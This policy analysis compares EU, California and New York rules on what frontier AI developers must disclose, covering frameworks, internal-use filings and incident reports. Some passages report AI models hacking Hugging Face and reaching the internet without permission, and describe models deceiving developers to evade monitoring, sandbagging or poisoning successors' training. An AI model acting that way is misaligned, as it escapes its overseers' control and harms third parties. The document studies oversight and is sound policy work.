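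There is little sign so far that signing the Code makes a company more open. *MÖVE* (2026), a June benchmark of 39 language models for the German public sector, gave models from signatories an average transparency score of 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest. Signatories did better on information about use and deployment, but worse on training data and on computing and energy. This is probably partly because more of the non-signatories' models are free to download, and releasing a model this way requires more documentation. The comparison was also made before the AI Office could impose fines.

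## What California and New York require developers to publish

Section 22757.12 of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can keep its risk assessments from the public unless publication is "necessary". New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same duties as SB 53 but isn't in force yet. Anyone can read the published documents online, so most third countries will rely on them more than on any other source of information.

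### The framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics.

| The framework must describe how the developer | The developer decides |
|---|---|
| Builds national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework | Which standards to use |
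| Sets and checks thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie, and whether to have several tiers |
| Applies safeguards based on the results | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Reviews assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company | Who makes the decision, and what would stop a release |
| Uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards | How much they see |
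| Updates the framework, and judges when a modified model needs a new transparency report | How large a change has to be |
| Protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Which attackers to defend against |
| Identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | How closely to watch its models |
| Makes sure that the company carries out these processes | Who is responsible |
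| Assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight | Which tests to run, and how often |

A framework can cover all ten topics without committing the company to much, because SB 53 does not specify tests, danger thresholds or a minimum level of detail. Two companies' models might both score 70% on a test of practical virology. A company with a threshold of 60% would have to treat its model as dangerous, while a company with a threshold of 80% could report that its model was below its threshold. Both would comply with the law, but a health ministry in Nairobi that read only the conclusions would think the second model safer.

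The law doesn't require outside evaluation either, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could be to use them rarely.

Still, the company violates SB 53 if it doesn't do what its own framework promises. If it has promised an outside review before every release, it can't skip the review because a competitor is about to launch. The rule also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

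A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to publish the review. If the framework stays the same, outsiders can't tell whether the developer found nothing to change or skipped the review.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material," so the developer makes the first judgment about which changes qualify. The delay could mislead readers. If a company raised a threshold on March 1 and released a model on March 10, it could wait until March 31 to publish the new framework. Until then, anyone who compared the model's results with the published thresholds would be using an outdated version. The company doesn't have to keep old versions online or mark its changes, so a ministry that relies on a framework should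 save a dated copy.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. There is no extension like the EU's.

The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Anyone, including a Kenyan official, can contact the developer this way, but the developer has no duty to answer.

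A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. These summaries can be short. A company could probably comply by writing that it had tested the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model was below every threshold, that two outside firms had each spent a week on it, and that a safety committee had approved the release. It wouldn't have to name the two firms or publish their conclusions. An official in Jakarta would learn little more from this than from the EU's minimum summary.

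A system card can serve as the report, and the leading companies' cards contain far more than the minimum. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, explains how users can choose which websites the model may visit to reduce risks such as leaked credentials. SB 53 probably doesn't require that explanation. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures, but expressly doesn't oblige them to. Much of what foreign readers find most useful in system cards is therefore voluntary, and companies could leave it out of future ones.

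Developers must publish a transparency report on a model only when they make it available to a third party. Releasing it to a few chosen customers counts, but lending it to outside testers or using it inside the company does not. Confidential filings cover internal use instead. In late July 2026, the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish a transparency report on them. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not fall under any of California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

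### Redactions

Both states let a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

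The duty to describe a redaction, which the EU's Measure 10.2 lacks, is useful to readers abroad. If a company wrote that it had removed two paragraphs on testing its model for nuclear risks for national security reasons, other countries would at least know that the tests took place and could ask the US government about them.

Developers can redact information to protect US national security, but not the national security of other countries. This probably won't lead them to publish many details that endanger other countries, since the "public safety" ground for redaction has no territorial limit and would cover most such details. Other countries are more likely to miss out on information they need. For example, a government may badly want to know how well a model can break into the control systems of a power grid. If publishing the answer would harm US security, the developer can withhold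 it without having to consider what other countries lose.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company that tests or adapts a model for the Pentagon might therefore have another reason to omit information from its published disclosures. The RAISE Act has no such clause.

Developers may seldom need to redact anything from a transparency report, because they only have to summarise their tests. A company can leave an awkward test out of its summary without marking a redaction or explaining the omission, although it could be penalised if the summary is misleading. A report with no marked redactions may therefore still be incomplete.

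### How New York's law differs

Duties under New York's RAISE Act begin on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to publish anything under it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A later amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's text on publication, including the ten topics, the 30-day rule, the four summaries and the system-card clause.

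| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | "Describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Models covered | No territorial limit in the text | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Exceptions | Strict conflict with a federal contract | Academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities; the Empire AI research consortium and its institute |
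| Who can add publication duties | The Legislature | The legislature, or the DFS office by regulation |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed |

New York's framework rule could be more demanding than California's because it includes the words "in detail." A two-page framework covering all ten topics might be enough in California but would be hard to defend in New York. Companies will probably write one framework for both states, in which case readers everywhere would benefit from the added detail. How much detail is enough will remain uncertain until the office or a court decides.

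The RAISE Act's territorial limit hardly matters for a chatbot on general sale, because people in New York use it too, but it could matter for a model made for one foreign market. If a San Francisco company released a substantially modified model only in Indonesia, SB 53 would probably require a transparency report, because its definition of deployment doesn't depend on where the customer is. The RAISE Act would require one only if the company had developed the model partly in New York or was running it there.

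The most important difference may turn out to be New York's rulemaking power, which could let the state make developers publish more without passing another law. The DFS office can adopt regulations to implement the Act and consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident and a duty to send frameworks to the office.

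California has no equivalent rulemaking power. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill gave that power to the Attorney General, but the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology send recommendations to the Legislature. The first are due by January 1, 2027, and they concern only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. To get more detail without rulemaking, the state would have to use guidance, cases brought by its Attorney General, or an amendment to the law.

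New York's AI oversight office is still very small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office opened registration on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New publication rules are probably some way off. However, Governor Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI, and a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

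A large frontier developer's disclosure statement must name its main owners and a contact person for enquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a foreign ministry would count. Even if it did, the ministry would have to find the contact person some other way, because the office can't include contact details in the list it publishes.

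### What developers published in SB 53's first year

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, is voluntary, and describes what the company thinks best practice should be even where that differs from the law. Other countries therefore shouldn't assume that California can enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

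OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had publicly complained under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, under the framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

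OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the new model's system card. The public record doesn't show who was right, but the dispute shows a weakness in the 30-day rule. A company has to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but it can describe a new reading of the old text as a clarification. An official who had read only the framework would have expected safeguards that OpenAI didn't think it had promised.

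Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest review of the new frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies, and they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and the company's internal use of its models, while Meta's explains in more detail how the company identifies risks. But the experts gave none of the five more than a B- for its safety framework.

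| Developer | Grade for safety framework | What reviewers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Thresholds with numbers, tied to risk |
| OpenAI | C+ | Measurable thresholds; no power for leaders to override the company's safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Measurable thresholds; clarity about who can stop a release |
| Meta | C- | Measurable thresholds; a way to audit the framework |
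| xAI | D | A procedure that links a breached threshold to the decision to release |

The Index uses evidence up to June 3, less than a week after OpenAI published its new framework. It does not test legal compliance, and most of these gaps are probably lawful. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it defines its thresholds, but not to express them in numbers. xAI's gap comes closest to a breach, because a framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

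Whether or not it is lawful, leaving out the numbers makes the documents much less useful abroad. If a company's threshold is "significant help" to someone building a biological weapon, even an outside expert who has the test scores can't tell whether the model has crossed it. A third country that can't run the tests itself has to accept the company's judgment.

### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

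Sceptics can argue that SB 53 merely requires what the leading companies were already doing. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. Anthropic, which supported the bill, described the bill's requirements as "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The law is also much weaker than the Legislature's first attempt, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach in SB 53 "very light-touch" in its analysis.

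Others doubt that disclosure is enough, whichever developers have to make it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found that it met them only partly at best. It concluded that the law makes companies disclose what they intend to do but doesn't provide proof that they have done it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

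The best reply to the sceptics is that voluntary publication was patchy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a safety policy, and that four more joined later. METR counted only twelve companies that had published one. Under SB 53, a company that becomes a large frontier developer next year will have to publish a framework whether or not it has promised to. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

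The law also makes it harder for a company to give up a commitment without anyone noticing. Anthropic itself argues that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" once they are law. But SB 53 doesn't stop a company from abandoning one openly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. A company that changes such a pledge in its framework has to publish the new text and its reasons. If the pledge is only in a voluntary policy, the company may not have to publish either.

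The first year's evidence fits both views. The five American companies improved their frameworks as the deadlines approached, but the EU's deadlines fell in the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to California. The reviewers may also have contributed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

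The sceptics are probably right about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at least for now. Their system cards contain roughly what these companies would have published without the law, and much more than it requires. The law probably matters more for Meta and xAI, which are large American companies but less forthcoming. It also lets readers hold all five companies to what they publish. Even a vague framework is a written record, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that regulators and others can use such a record if a company's safety claims later prove incomplete or misleading.

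CSIS sees an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, and points to a law in Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Such laws will do less for countries where people mostly use Chinese models. When the Index closed in June 2026, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published frameworks. Even if SB 53 applies to them, California might struggle to enforce it against companies based in Hangzhou or Beijing.

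## Confidential filings on models used inside the company

AI companies use some models only internally, to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. California and New York don't require transparency reports on these models. Instead, large frontier developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks.

### Why unreleased models matter abroad

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Outsiders sometimes see what these models can do, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a ministry in Nairobi can't tell from a proof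 whether the same model could hack a bank.

Researchers and staff are also debating whether companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. Companies that did so wouldn't have to publish test results for their most capable models, and their new system cards would describe only weaker ones.

A model can do harm in a country where it is not on sale. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they attacked Hugging Face in July, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test, and described one of the models as a pre-release model "even more capable" than its GPT-5.6 Sol. The models could as easily have attacked a hospital in Jakarta, and the Indonesian government might not have known that the pre-release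 model existed.

Internal models can also affect the products that companies sell later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues at MATS Research, warns that a model used for AI research could tamper with safety studies, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors. A bank in Nairobi might then buy one of those successors without knowing which model helped build it.

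### What California receives

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES has no express power to reject the schedule. A company could try filing once a year, although that would be hard to defend as reasonable if it replaced its internal models every few months.

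What Cal OES learns depends on which assessments of internal use the company has promised in its framework. The summaries should have plenty to cover if the company has promised monthly tests, but may contain very little if its promise is vague. The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so the company may not have to name the model, give its scores or say how many employees use it.

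SB 53 also doesn't define "internal use", so a company running tests like OpenAI's in July could argue that it is developing the model, not using it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk supports that argument by listing "development" and "use" separately. But people at the company are plainly running the model, and a test can be as dangerous as any other task. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

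Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a foreign ministry that requested one would almost certainly get nothing. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that these assessments could contain information that threatens public safety.

A company that has kept to the default schedule since January should have sent about three summaries by now, but outsiders can't check. Cal OES will publish an annual report from 2027, but the law only requires the report to cover incidents. The law also requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries. A company that fails to send a summary risks a fine only if the state notices that it is missing.

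### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this, with a few changes in the final text of the New York State Senate's S. 8828.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule other than every three months | The developer sets it | The developer requests it, and the DFS office must agree |
| Access within the agency | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know |
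| Public records requests | Exempt | Probably exempt, despite an apparent drafting mistake |
| Agency's annual report | Incidents only, from January 2027 | Incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, from January 2028 |

The office could use its power over the schedule to get better summaries. For instance, it might let a company file every six months if the company agreed to include test scores.

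The annual report could help other countries more. The office could write, for example, that three of the five companies that filed had internal models much better at hacking than any model on sale. It would have to leave out trade secrets and anything that could harm public safety or US national security, but a count like that might not reveal either.

The exemption from New York's Freedom of Information Law appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports on internal use under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The equivalent reference in California's law is correct, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the exemption. A court would probably reject an argument that this mistake makes the summaries public, because section 1421 doesn't require any confidential report on internal use and the Act tells the office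 to restrict access to the summaries. The Freedom of Information Law also has an exception for trade secrets.

New York may supervise companies more actively than California does. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, calls DFS "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country" in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. But the office that will receive the summaries is still tiny, so it may take some time before it regulates that aggressively.

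### The disclosure statement

A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date.

In the statement, the company gives the names it does business under, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. Section 1428, as codified and published by the New York State Senate, also requires the company to disclose certain owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A company that is publicly traded, or has a publicly traded ultimate parent, has to list only those who own at least half. Anthropic has gone public, so it may have nobody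 to list.

The office's public list of filers must leave out the contact details, but the Act doesn't stop the office from adding addresses or owners. The Act also doesn't exempt disclosure statements from public records requests. A foreign ministry could therefore try requesting a developer's statement to find out whether a rival state's investment fund owns part of the company, although New York's general exceptions for privacy and trade secrets might let the office withhold some of it.

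Other countries will probably learn nothing new from seeing OpenAI or Google on the list, because the list doesn't have to name any models. They could learn more from seeing a company that doesn't sell AI. If a Manhattan hedge fund with $2 billion in revenue trained a frontier model for its own trading, it would have to file, and its appearance on the list might be the first public sign of the model.

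A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The Attorney General can also seek the Act's larger penalties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, interprets these as applying to a missing disclosure statement.

### How far the EU rules reach

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under one of its recitals, the duties for general-purpose models also shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

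If a company used an unreleased model to screen its customers' conversations for abuse, the AI Office could argue that the model was essential to the service. That argument would be harder to make for a model that only designed experiments for the company's researchers.

The Code of Practice covers some internal use before a model's release, but companies usually report it afterward. If a company used a model internally for eight months before selling it in Europe, the AI Office should learn about those months from the Model Report, around the time of release. If the company never sells the model, it doesn't have to file a Model Report.

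The AI Office may learn earlier that a model exists or is coming. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. A company that never planned to sell the model could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission. An official could also infer from the six-month plans in signatories' Model Reports, or the forecasts in their frameworks, that a stronger model was coming, but wouldn't get its test results.

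The EU may have a stronger claim to information once an internal model has done damage. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies might not have to report similar incidents in future.

### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a public summary and a more detailed report for regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would update both every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The proposal covers any model, released or not, that does sensitive work inside the company, such as training other models or maintaining the systems they run on, because a model with that access poses risks that a customer's copy doesn't.

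The full list includes how much of the company's computing goes to internal models, who has access to them, and how long the models work without human direction, from seconds to days. Four questions have priority because the answers would be useful and providing them would put little burden on companies.

| Question for the company | What another government could learn |
|---|---|
| How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? | Whether to prepare for attacks that no public model could carry out |
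| What safeguards apply to internal models? | How likely the company is to stop a model before it harms outsiders |
| Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond? | Whether the response includes warning possible victims |
| How many changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | How easily a faulty internal model could affect the next one on sale |

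Some companies already publish part of what these filings cover. Anthropic reported test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a large increase in hacking ability. It also disclosed that it had tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs that they are pursuing the wrong goals. These disclosures are voluntary, and companies choose which models and results to include.

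David Rein of METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses. METR later published a report on the risks of using AI models internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, after all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. Foreign governments can read METR's findings, which are probably a better guide to these risks than anything a company writes about itself.

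### Secrecy and a public minimum

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help a thief, and possibly a model that was trying to avoid detection. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research could push competitors to hurry. Companies may also be more candid in private. If they had to publish every weakness they found in their procedures, they might search less thoroughly.

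These arguments are much weaker against a short public statement. A company could say that it has an internal model far better at hacking than any it sells, and that people review the model's actions, without explaining how the monitoring works. Competitors might still react, but they can already read about these models in the press. A hospital in Jakarta that knew such models existed would have more reason to fix security flaws in its computers quickly.

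Outsiders would find a public statement hard to verify without access to the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the written record leaves companies little incentive to mislead. That may be optimistic, since a company under competitive pressure could have plenty of reasons to play down a risk. Still, more people could notice a false statement if it were public rather than confidential, including employees and evaluators who had seen the model.

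A public minimum wouldn't need to create much extra work, because large frontier developers already have to write the summaries for California. Neither California's nor New York's law forbids developers from publishing redacted versions of their own summaries, so other governments could ask them to do so now.

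## Incident reports and who receives them

All three laws require developers to tell a regulator when one of their models is involved in serious harm. These reports are due within days, so they can reach officials long before the next routine filing. But the reports are confidential, and none of the laws requires the developer or the regulator to notify the country where the harm happened.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
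|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; infringement of fundamental rights rules | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | Largely the same as California |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
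| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | The DFS office |
| What is published | Nothing required | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 | Yearly report, from January 2028 |
| Required notice to a third country | None | None | None |

### What counts in California and New York

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

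- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

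If a spy agency stole a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. Other governments would want to know much sooner, because the thief could remove the model's safeguards and use the model against them.

Many crimes committed with a model's help also fall outside the definition. Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down the computers of a hospital in Jakarta, and three patients die. The developer hasn't lost control of the model in any obvious sense, since the model did what its users asked. Three deaths are also far below the threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, not counting falls in share prices.

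An attack meant to kill thousands but that killed ten is a harder case. California's definition of an incident includes harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and doesn't repeat the figure of 50, so the state could argue that the developer had to report the attack.

Deception is the only category of incident that can apply when nobody has been harmed. Outsiders are unlikely to notice it, and the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk.

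The whistleblower section of the same law defines a critical safety incident more broadly. It includes theft of model weights even if the theft only damages property, and it covers any foundation model. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't change what a company must report.

SB 53 requires both small and large frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones.

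New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's definition of an incident. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Once the Act takes effect, New York officials should therefore hear about incidents first, although a company reporting within three days may not yet know much about the cause.

### What counts in the EU

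Under Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches have a shorter deadline than deaths, probably because an attack on computers can spread while officials wait.

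The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code also covers harm that a model led to only indirectly. In the Jakarta case, a signatory would probably have to report within five days, because its model had contributed to a cyberattack. The Code's deadlines do not require the victims to be in Europe. Officials in Brussels might be reading a report on the attack while the Indonesian government was still trying to find out what had happened.

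However, companies may be able to dispute the duty to report cyberattacks. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definition of a term prevails over any other. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and infringed rights, but it doesn't list cybersecurity breaches separately. A company whose model broke into a network and damaged nothing could argue that it had nothing to report. The AI Office could reply that the company had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

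Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, don't have these deadlines. The Act itself only tells them to report "without undue delay".

The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, and developers don't have to file a separate report for one. If engineers stopped a model just before it shut down a power station, the AI Office might not hear about it until a similar attempt succeeded. The developer would then have to include in its report on that incident any connected pattern of near misses it had noticed.

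### What the reports contain

A signatory's first report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that it was involved. It also covers the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the company must update the report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must analyse the root cause, including how any safeguards failed. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make company lawyers less reluctant to send one.

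California requires much less. Cal OES's form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may send an amended report when it learns more but doesn't have to. The law doesn't require the form to cover where the harm occurred or who the victims were, so Cal OES might not know that another country was affected.

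### Why the affected country may not hear

The "national competent authorities" in the Code are those of EU member states, so a developer could report a death in Lagos to the AI Office fully and on time without notifying the Nigerian government.

California's 24-hour rule comes closest to requiring notice abroad. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". For a danger in Nairobi, the Kenyan police would be a sensible choice. But the requirement is qualified by "as required by law" and leaves the choice of authority open, so a developer that called the FBI instead would probably have complied. The rule also applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

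People in other countries can send information to these authorities more easily than they can get it from them. Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, and the law doesn't require them to live in California, although Cal OES can choose whether to review their reports. Signatories of the Code must help users and other third parties report incidents to the company or to the authorities. A hospital in Jakarta could therefore report an incident to both Cal OES and the EU authorities, but neither would have to share what it knew in return.

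A government could rely on its own laws instead. Many countries require a hacked company to report the breach, and the victim is often the first to notice it. But the victim may not know whether an AI model was involved, or which one.

### The yearly summaries

From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out the kinds of information that developers may redact from their own documents, such as trade secrets. SB 53 doesn't expressly require Cal OES to post the report online, but reports to the Legislature are normally public and the law doesn't make this one confidential.

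A foreign reader could learn from the Cal OES report how many incidents the agency had reviewed and perhaps how many involved deception or models in internal use. After a few years, the reader could see whether the numbers were rising. Cal OES won't name the company or the model in the report, and it probably won't disclose where the harm happened. If there is only one incident in a year, almost any description would identify the company, so Cal OES may give little more than the number.

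A count of zero would be hard to interpret. It could mean that models behaved well, companies failed to report, or incidents fell outside a narrow definition. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's. Developers could then follow that rule without sending anything to the state, which could lower the count.

Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a second anonymised report, on warnings from employees protected by the whistleblower rules. A foreign ministry could compare the two reports. If Cal OES counted no incidents in a year when a dozen employees reported serious dangers, the ministry would have good reason to question the companies.

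The DFS office's first yearly report, due by January 2028, can cover more than reported incidents, so it could describe a serious near miss that California's summary would leave out. The two states' incident counts may also be worth comparing, because their definitions are very similar and mostly the same companies will file in both. A large gap might mean that one state was missing reports.

### Who learned about the Hugging Face attack

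In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

The two companies' statements, together with remarks by EU officials, show who learned of it and how.

| Date in 2026 | Who was told | By whom and how |
|---|---|---|
| By July 16 | Law enforcement agencies | Hugging Face, in a report |
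| July 16 | The public | Hugging Face, in a blog post that couldn't identify the model |
| July 20 | Hugging Face | OpenAI, directly |
| Before OpenAI's post of July 21, according to EU officials | European Commission | OpenAI, privately |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI, in a blog post |
| By July 28 | Owners of other affected accounts | OpenAI, directly |
| August 26 | The public | OpenAI, in a technical report |

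Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't name the law enforcement agencies the company contacted. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own models, and by July 20 it had evidence connecting them to the attack.

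According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, nine days after the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began. Reporting deadlines run from when a company finds out, so a five-day deadline would have ended two weeks after the intrusion began.

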